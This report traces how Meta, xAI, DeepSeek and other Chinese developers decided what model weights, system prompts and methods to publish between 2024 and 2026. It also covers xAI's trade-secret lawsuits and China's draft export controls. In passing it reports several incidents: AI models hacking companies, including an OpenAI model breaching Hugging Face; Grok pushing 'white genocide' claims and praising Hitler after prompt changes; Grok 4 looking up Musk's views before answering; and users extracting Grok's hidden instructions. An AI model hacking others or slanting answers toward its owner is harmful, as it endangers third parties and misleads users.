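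That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it does not explain why Meta would publish the weights, since Google built Gemini and keeps its weights private. Zuckerberg argued that a model needs tools, compatible chips and people who know how to use it, and that these would not develop around a model only Meta used. He wanted Llama to become the industry standard, much as Linux, a free operating system, had overtaken closed versions of Unix.

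He also expected outsiders' improvements to save Meta money. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, because suppliers then standardized on them. The comparison only partly works, because a manufacturer that makes a published server design more cheaply can sell the result back to Meta, whereas outsiders who adapt Llama's weights usually contribute little to the next training run. Outsiders do contribute software for running models, such as Gerganov's llama.cpp, which Meta was still relying on to distribute a model in 2026.

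Zuckerberg's third argument was that Meta, unlike OpenAI, was not in the business of selling access to models, so publishing Llama would not undercut its revenue. This was broadly true, since Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising. But according to a later filing by authors who had sued Meta, it also took a share of the revenue of some companies that hosted Llama. Time pointed out that Meta had another commercial incentive, because free models put financial pressure on its competitors.

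On security, Zuckerberg argued in the letter that closing models would not keep them from China. He wrote that stealing models "that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy" and that most technology companies were far from making such theft hard. He thought that if only closed models existed, a few large companies and hostile states would have the best ones, while universities and small businesses would go without.

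Zuckerberg was right that a model could fit on a thumb drive, since the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and one-terabyte drives exist. But limits on outbound data would still slow a thief who had to copy it over a network. RAND had concluded two months earlier that no developer could yet stop the most capable states from stealing weights, which supports his pessimism. Secrecy is still useful because it forces an intelligence service to spend money and risk discovery to steal the weights, while publishing makes them free to states and criminals alike. Even after one service has stolen a closed model, most criminals still cannot get it.

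Zuckerberg also argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Time reported that safety researchers disagreed, saying open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to worse.

In an April 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a model's abilities changed in a way that made releasing it irresponsible.

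### A new laboratory and a closed model

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, again with downloadable weights, but the models impressed few developers. That summer the company formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered researchers at its competitors very large sums to join.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". SiliconANGLE (2025) read this as a pullback. A Meta spokesperson said the company's position had not changed and that it expected to train both open and closed models. Both readings are defensible because in 2024 Zuckerberg had presented openness as the plan but allowed for exceptions.

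The new laboratory also changed how Meta's researchers worked. The New York Times reported that its core team, TBD Lab, sat in a separate area near Zuckerberg's office. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added a review that researchers at FAIR, its older, more academic AI group, had to pass before publishing. A separate office is weak evidence of compartmentalization, which depends on who can open which documents. The review is closer to what Google DeepMind's researchers described, but it is less restrictive than a six-month embargo.

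On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Lab, and kept its weights private. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Safety does not explain Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed very well. *Life After Llama* notes that the model led on some tests of health knowledge and image understanding but trailed in coding and AI agent tasks. Models that were better at coding were already on sale. Jewish World Review gives a commercial explanation, that Meta had begun to prioritize proprietary models it could charge people to use.

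### Back to open weights, with a delay

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that superintelligence would be most dangerous if it were controlled by a single company, government or AI system. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer, which would let one person win unfairly in court if nobody else had one, but would make the courts work better than they do now if everyone did. He likewise expected widespread access to help cybersecurity defenders find and fix flaws.

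The argument works better for lawyers than for weapons. Two equally skilled lawyers can cancel each other out, but a hospital with an AI model as good as its attacker's still has to repair every serious flaw in its software, while the attacker needs to find only one. Zuckerberg answered that defenders would have more computing power, and that governments should see new models before training is finished. For biological weapons, he proposed controlling physical materials rather than knowledge.

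Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026) that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

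The same day, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark and compressed Glimmer's weights from more than 55 gigabytes to under 20 so that it would run on a good home computer, according to Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026). Its Apache 2.0 licence is approved by the Open Source Initiative and does not limit who can use the model or for what purpose. This removed the old objection to Llama's terms, though Meta still did not publish everything that went into the model.

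Zuckerberg also defended distillation in the essay, saying that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. Meta's own licence for Llama 2 had forbidden developers to train competing models on Llama 2's outputs.

Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, Meta promised to open a version of it (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026), and it did so on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes, so those computers must run a compressed copy.

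Muse Spark Open's licence was more restrictive than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's release thresholds. It published test results with the weights but said a full evaluation report would follow. Meta cannot recall the model if outsiders find a serious problem in that report.

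Zuckerberg had announced in August that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This gives people other than Zuckerberg a formal say, but he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who obstruct him.

Three days before opening Muse Spark, Meta introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, without publishing their weights. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), developers could use Wonder through an API. Wonder Full was available only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Wonder Full 56 points on its index of model ability, two behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

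### Which of the 2024 reasons had changed

Meta now sold access to its models. It charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5. If Meta published Wonder's weights, other companies could host the model and charge less. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that OpenAI and others kept their models closed for this reason.

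He had also changed his mind about how much a short lead was worth. In 2024 he wrote that open-sourcing any one model would not give away a large advantage, because competitors would have something similar, but in the 2026 essay he wrote that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for ten weeks, and by the time it released the weights it had already built Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Meta seems to sell a model while it is new and release the weights once it has something better. It has not described its policy that way, however, and the extra safety training would also have taken time.

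The new view is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's earlier argument that China could easily steal closed models. If it could, keeping the weights secret would not preserve a two-month lead over China. Secrecy could still preserve a lead over other American companies, because they would risk a lawsuit if they used stolen weights.

Meta still had reason to avoid depending on its competitors, but it could do that by owning Muse, whether or not anyone else could download it. A business that builds its product on Muse Wonder now depends on Meta's prices and rules, much as Meta depends on Apple's.

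The benefits Meta got from outsiders' improvements had not changed much either. Muse Spark Open runs on llama.cpp and several other programs that outsiders helped to build. But Meta could get those benefits by publishing its second-best model instead of its best.

Competition for developers had meanwhile become a stronger reason to publish. In 2024 Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models. By August 2026 Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had taken the lead, according to *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

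## 2024–2026: xAI publishes weights and prompts and sues over trade secrets

By 2026 Meta had begun to release a model's weights once it had something better to sell. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had done roughly the same from the start. Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, alleging among other things that it had abandoned openness. Less than three weeks later, xAI published the weights of its first language model.

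### Two releases of older models

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), dated 17 March, offered the weights and architecture of a model with 314 billion parameters. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of separate "experts" and only some of them work on each token. About a quarter of Grok-1's weights are active at a time, so it needs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 79 billion parameters. The computer running it still has to hold all 314 billion.

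xAI used the Apache 2.0 licence, the one Meta later chose for Muse Glimmer. But it published only the base model, as it stood when the first stage of training ended in October 2023. A base model continues text and has had no training in conversation, so people who downloaded Grok-1 did not get the chatbot that xAI's customers were using. xAI also left out the training data and Grok's live data connections, as Verdict noted. Eleven days later it announced a stronger model, Grok-1.5.

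The second release came in August 2025. Musk described the model, which he called Grok 2.5, as xAI's best of the previous year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* records that xAI released the finished model's weights but no base weights, training code or information about the data.

| | Grok-1 | Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
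| Released | March 2024 | August 2025 |
| Parameters | 314 billion | 268 billion |
| Weights | Base model only | Finished model only |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own, with restrictions |
| Age | Five months after base training ended | About a year; xAI had since launched Grok 3 and Grok 4 |

Ha (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* that the AI engineer Tim Kellogg called the new licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". xAI barred people from using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, much as Meta had done with Llama 2. Press accounts differ on how much business use the licence allowed. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* calls it non-commercial, while Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* says only that it limited commercial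 derivatives. Earlier that month OpenAI, which Musk had criticized as closed, had released two open-weight models that were newer than Grok 2.5 under the less restrictive Apache 2.0 licence.

Musk also promised to release Grok 3 in about six months, or around February 2026. xAI appears not to have done so.

### What a published prompt can show

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X, Musk's social network, asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization early that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

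GitHub keeps every version of a file, so readers can see the instructions xAI says it gave Grok, and when and how they changed. If Grok starts answering questions about baseball with remarks about South Africa, readers can look for an instruction that would explain it. If there isn't one, the cause could be an instruction that other software adds, the posts Grok has just read, or its training. Readers also have to trust that xAI is running the prompt it put on GitHub. Users can partly check this, because they can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions. In February 2025, before xAI published its prompts, users found this way that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

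The arrangement had its first serious test within two months, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X on 8 July 2025. Outsiders soon found that xAI had added a line to the public prompt days earlier, telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. xAI removed the line the same day, and outsiders could see that change as well.

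Four days later xAI gave a different explanation. It said an update to other code, late on 7 July, had given Grok old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. xAI said it had found the harmful lines by experiment. By this account, the main cause was outside the published prompt. The line in the published prompt may have contributed, but only xAI could test this by rerunning Grok with and without each instruction.

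The same week, Simon Willison, the programmer who had compared OpenAI's mission statements, showed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contentious question. He found no instruction in its prompt to do this. xAI later said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Readers could not have predicted this behavior from the prompt, even if they had all of it.

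### Late safety reports and a dismissed engineer

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it publicly for this. It published one in August, together with a final version of its risk management framework, for which it had missed its own deadline in May. Customers had therefore been using Grok 4 for about six weeks before they could read xAI's account of its dangers.

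SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. In June, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued both companies in a California court, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, days before he was due to present findings on Grok's safety and political bias. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reports that he blames his former supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk, and says Musk had told managers to test properly. He alleges that Ba misrepresented data about a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that the European Union required.

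These are untested allegations from a man seeking damages, and he filed them days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when they would do the most harm. If the claim about Grok Code 1 is true, though, the reliability of xAI's safety reports matters more than their lateness. There is little sign that the merger changed what xAI publishes. The company, which the legal press now calls SpaceXAI, also continued its lawsuit against OpenAI.

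### Why the law favours restricted access

California does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. A researcher can leave xAI and join OpenAI immediately, so xAI's main legal protection is trade secret law.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. To win, the owner must also prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent. Improper means include theft, lying, breaking a duty of confidence, and spying, such as by hiding a recorder in a conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors accused a former OpenAI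 engineer of doing this. Working out the same idea independently is lawful.

Suppose two labs each lose the same note on how to order training data. The first lab kept it in a folder that only eight people could open, all of whom had signed confidentiality agreements, and logged each visit. The second had posted it in a channel read by 3,000 employees and contractors. The first lab can easily show that it took reasonable measures to keep the note secret, and it has only eight people to investigate, while the second may have no case. Even a developer that never worries about spies therefore has a reason to restrict internal access and keep records of it.

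xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li duly lists the company's precautions. They include background checks, security training with a test at the end, encrypted disks, a written security policy and a confidentiality agreement for every employee. xAI says it gave Li "restricted and controlled access". Yet it also says that he was responsible for parts of its entire technology stack, so the restriction can't have kept him from very much.

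xAI's staff had been careless elsewhere. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an employee had left a key to xAI's private models in public code on GitHub. Some of the models seemed to be for work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. A security firm had warned the employee at the start of March, but the key still worked almost two months later. Courts ask for reasonable measures, not perfect ones, so this would hardly cost xAI all its trade secrets. It would give a defendant's lawyer something to bring up.

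### xAI against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of about twenty engineers and helped train Grok. In the summer of 2025 he sold roughly $7 million of his shares. According to xAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account on 25 July, the day he received the last of the money. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files first, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August signed a statement that he had returned everything.

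xAI noticed on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such copying. The software had evidently recorded it without preventing it, and seventeen days had passed. xAI says that Li then admitted the theft in two meetings and in a handwritten note, with his lawyer present. It also says he agreed to open his accounts but did not supply the new password for the one that mattered most, which he said he had forgotten.

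On 28 August xAI sued Li for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, fraud and breaking California's computer-access law. Li's defence at first focused mainly on self-incrimination. His lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order but objected that parts of it could force Li to give evidence against himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

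On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to fourteen days (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). She also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. She let him object to some of the demands on constitutional grounds.

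A temporary order like this preserves the evidence and doesn't settle who is right. As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Li misappropriated anything. If xAI's description of his note is accurate, its case against him is strong. Li had already lost a lot, since OpenAI says he never worked there.

### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. xAI brought a federal trade-secret claim and two claims under California law, one for interfering with its employees and one for unfair competition.

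According to xAI, an OpenAI recruiter told Li by private message that he had been sent a link, apparently to cloud storage, and the next day Li uploaded xAI's source code to a personal account. xAI also alleged that Li shared secrets in a job presentation and that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied code before moving to OpenAI.

In its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI replied that xAI had described things other people did. It said that the link led to personnel paperwork and that the presentation never took place. It added that, even in xAI's version, Li had put the code in his own account and Fraiture had deleted his copy before starting at OpenAI. Of other recruits who had merely known xAI's secrets, OpenAI wrote, "Mere access is not misuse." It also argued that California's trade-secret statute displaced the two state claims.

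xAI filed a longer complaint, and Lin dismissed it on 24 February 2026. It described eight former employees, as Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*, reported. Two had kept work chats on their own devices, one had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI, and two weren't accused of taking anything, according to Courthouse News. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of these people, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

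A stolen training method leaves no obvious mark on the finished model, a problem that Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines. Any proof would be in the competitor's internal files, which a plaintiff can normally see only after persuading a judge that its accusation is plausible. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but Lin refused, saying it should have done that before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees. The plausibility requirement is hard on a company whose secrets really were stolen, but without it any developer could search a competitor's files by suing over each person who changed jobs.

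xAI amended its complaint again in March, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Asking a new hire to talk about past work was not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit*, reports that she considered further amendment "futile". OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees. Lin refused on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, recounts.

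Lin never found that OpenAI's systems were free of xAI's secrets. She found that xAI had not alleged enough to justify looking.

### The fight over training data

xAI also went to court to avoid disclosing information itself. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI, including whether they used synthetic data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and reaches back to models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI sued the state's attorney general three days before that date. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and compel it to speak.

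In March Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case proceeds. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A summary could in principle reveal something useful to competitors, such as an unusual data source they had overlooked, but xAI had to identify a particular secret that the summary would reveal, and it hadn't persuaded Bernal that there was one.

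### Old weights and current methods

xAI's release of Grok 2.5 was legally consistent with its suing over Grok's current code. Publication ends secrecy only for what the owner publishes, and someone who downloads old weights cannot read the training recipe from them. But xAI slightly overstated its claim. Five days after Musk announced the release, it told the court in the Li case that trade secrets protected "nearly all" of its developments, including model weights and system prompts, although anyone could already download two sets of its weights and read many of its prompts. This probably made no difference to the case, because xAI was not accusing Li of taking published files.

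Musk's criticism of OpenAI is harder to reconcile with xAI's conduct. In the remarks that Verdict quoted in 2024, he objected that OpenAI had become a "closed-source, maximum-profit company". xAI keeps its best weights, its data and its training methods just as private. The second model it released was older at release than the first had been and had a stricter licence, and the third seems not to have been released. xAI published its prompts only after one of them had embarrassed the company. On the whole, it has published what had already lost most of its commercial value. This is sensible for a business and consistent with Musk's agreement in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science.

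## 2024–2026: Chinese developers publish weights and methods

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, publishes the weights of its newest models at launch, whereas xAI waits until its models are older. DeepSeek also publishes papers on how it built its models.

### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a technical report that gave the model's size, architecture, computing time and amount of training data. OpenAI had disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had been selling a model of this kind for four months without explaining the training method. DeepSeek's paper described a method in which the model attempts the same problem many times, the answers are checked automatically, and training reinforces the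 attempts that score above the average.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. It has used the same licence for every model since, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In February 2025 it also published some of the software it uses to train and run its models, including 3FS, a file system that supplies data to many processors at once. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, to which DeepSeek had added details about its data and the model's safety in response to the referees.

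Fortune (2026) reported the release of V4 that April. V4 has two versions, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, and anyone can download both.

### What a competitor can learn from V4

An ordinary transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token, and the model compares each new token with everything in it. After a million tokens, about the length of several long novels, this takes a great deal of memory and computation.

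*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper that accompanied the models, explains how DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for long inputs. V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of layer. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small component scores these entries, and the model reads only the 1,024 most relevant. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the model reads all of the roughly 7,800 entries that a million tokens produce. The model also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. If someone asks which clause of a very long contract limits the supplier's liability, the first kind of layer can find the passage, while the second covers the whole document in less detail.

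DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache memory as its predecessor, V3.2, in a million-token conversation. A competitor with enough memory to cache ten conversations of that length using V3.2's design could cache about a hundred using V4-Pro's.

Anyone who downloads the weights can work out the architecture, but the paper also gives the training settings. These include the learning rate at each stage and the length of the training texts, which DeepSeek increased in steps from about 4,000 tokens to a million. The model's error repeatedly jumped during training, and going back to an earlier saved copy didn't stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek describes two remedies that worked and gives their settings, but says it doesn't fully understand why they worked. Other labs would normally have to hire one of DeepSeek's engineers to learn these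 details.

### What it keeps back

DeepSeek describes V4's training data only by category, such as web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. Like other Chinese developers of open-weight models, it also withholds its full training code and data-preparation software, as ChinaTalk notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A well-funded competitor could copy V4's design from the paper, but would have to assemble more than 32 trillion tokens of its own to train it.

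The data DeepSeek withholds may be more valuable than what it publishes. In July 2026 a supposed transcript of a meeting between investors and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began to circulate online. In excerpts translated by The Low Down, Liang says that the main gap with American developers is in high-quality labelled data, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are working on labelling. Liang has not confirmed the transcript. If it is genuine, DeepSeek is publishing its algorithms but withholding what it finds hardest to produce. It may also be withholding the data because a full list could invite copyright claims or help settle accusations that it copied American models.

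DeepSeek also says little about its hardware. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company had publicly acknowledged owning 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 newer ones. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so publishing a complete inventory could cause legal trouble for DeepSeek's suppliers.

### Liang's argument

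Liang gave his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated. DeepSeek had just published an earlier method for shrinking the cache, and the interviewer asked whether competitors would quickly copy it. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was a team that had learned how to innovate.

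Liang said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers found it rewarding to see others build on their work. Sutskever had made a similar point about recruitment in 2016, but he expected OpenAI to become less open later. When the interviewer noted that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both gone from open to closed, Liang said, "We will not change to closed source."

Liang is probably right that secrecy only delays competitors, but a few months' delay can be worth a lot to a company selling a product. He acknowledged in the same interview that copying takes time and money even without secrets, and a published method reduces both. DeepSeek could share its work freely in 2024 because High-Flyer paid for everything and Liang was not much interested in winning customers.

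DeepSeek now has outside shareholders. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that it closed a $7 billion funding round in June 2026, with investors including the technology company Tencent and a state AI fund. They also report that Liang promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. According to The Low Down, he put up 40% of the money himself, which should make that promise easier to keep.

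### The commercial case

The MIT licence lets companies run V4 on their own computers without paying DeepSeek. Many customers pay for the API anyway, because running a model of that size takes expensive hardware and skilled engineers. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that its service could bring in $562,027 a day, 545% more than the cost of the computing, if every user paid R1's full price. Many did not, but the calculation suggests that DeepSeek could make money from a model it gave away.

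Chinese developers also give up less revenue by publishing than American ones would. They have too few advanced chips to serve every potential customer themselves, and publishing the weights lets companies with spare processors serve the rest.

Customers abroad may not trust a service hosted in China. A German bank that won't send its clients' records to Hangzhou can instead run a DeepSeek model in its own data centre, which keeps the records private. But the bank still can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, or whether someone trained it to behave badly in rare cases.

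Wide adoption is the clearest result of these releases. Fortune credits open weights with winning DeepSeek support from developers who had little money, particularly outside the United States and Europe. The Japanese company Rakuten launched the country's largest model in March 2026, partly with government funding. The model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

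### Who keeps the strongest model closed

Alibaba was publishing Qwen's weights before DeepSeek became famous, and DeepSeek's success encouraged other Chinese developers to do the same. By late 2026 their policies had begun to diverge.

| Developer | Leading model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, April 2026 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Open |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Open, after a security review |
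| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Closed |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day of its release, it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of coding ability, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot has since launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear whether that model's weights are public.

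Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max only through its API. It had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new release with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has alternated between open and closed flagships. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba says it will soon release smaller Qwen4 models with open weights, but it has given no sizes or date. Meta had adopted a similar compromise a few months earlier. ByteDance also keeps its best models closed.

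### What the Chinese government wants

For a long time Beijing mostly left the developers alone. It organized a shared repository of open models, which helped Chinese laboratories learn from one another while they were behind (The Diplomat, *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?*, 2024). In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a cycle in which the Communist Party loosens control over technology when it sees China as weak and tightens it when it sees China as strong. By their reasoning, the success of open models would eventually bring more control.

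In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. Reuters cited three unnamed people, two of whom said the limits might apply only to future models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the report was suggestive but far from conclusive. Later that month, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". China's planning ministry, however, tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. A standards body also began drafting rules for how developers release open models.

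The commerce ministry published its proposal on 16 October. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or core private technology of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten by some recognized measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use

No released Chinese model was thought to have passed the first threshold, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3 is over the second threshold, which limits size, while V4-Pro is under it. Developers could try to avoid the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third threshold is so broad that it could cover almost any leading model.

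The draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The controls would therefore most affect developers that publish their weights.

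The ministry also told companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include posting weights online, but the ministry has not made this clear.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it would have needed a licence under the draft. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson link the new caution among Chinese developers to the proposal, but they report no order to Alibaba. Like Meta with Muse Wonder, Alibaba also had a commercial reason to withhold weights, which was to protect its prices. When it withheld the weights of an earlier flagship in spring 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs, which Webster took as a sign that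 Alibaba had made the decision itself.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was not stopping open releases but was making clear it could. That seems right, since the draft would let officials decide case by case.

### Inside the companies

Liang described DeepSeek in 2024 as a company without hierarchies or separate departments, where anyone with an idea could use the training chips without asking. He was talking about computing power, not confidential documents, but keeping projects secret from colleagues would be hard in a company organized like that. In the minutes of the 2026 investor meeting, he reportedly said that researchers spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves.

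DeepSeek is more guarded towards outsiders. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials in its home province were screening potential investors in 2025 before they could meet its managers, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round after the transcript of the investor meeting spread, partly because the reports frustrated Liang.

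No reliable public account explains how DeepSeek protects weights before releasing them, or what employees at Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi may read about their colleagues' work. An open-weight developer still has unreleased models, data and plans to protect, so its publication policy is a poor guide to its internal security.

### Less about safety than American developers publish

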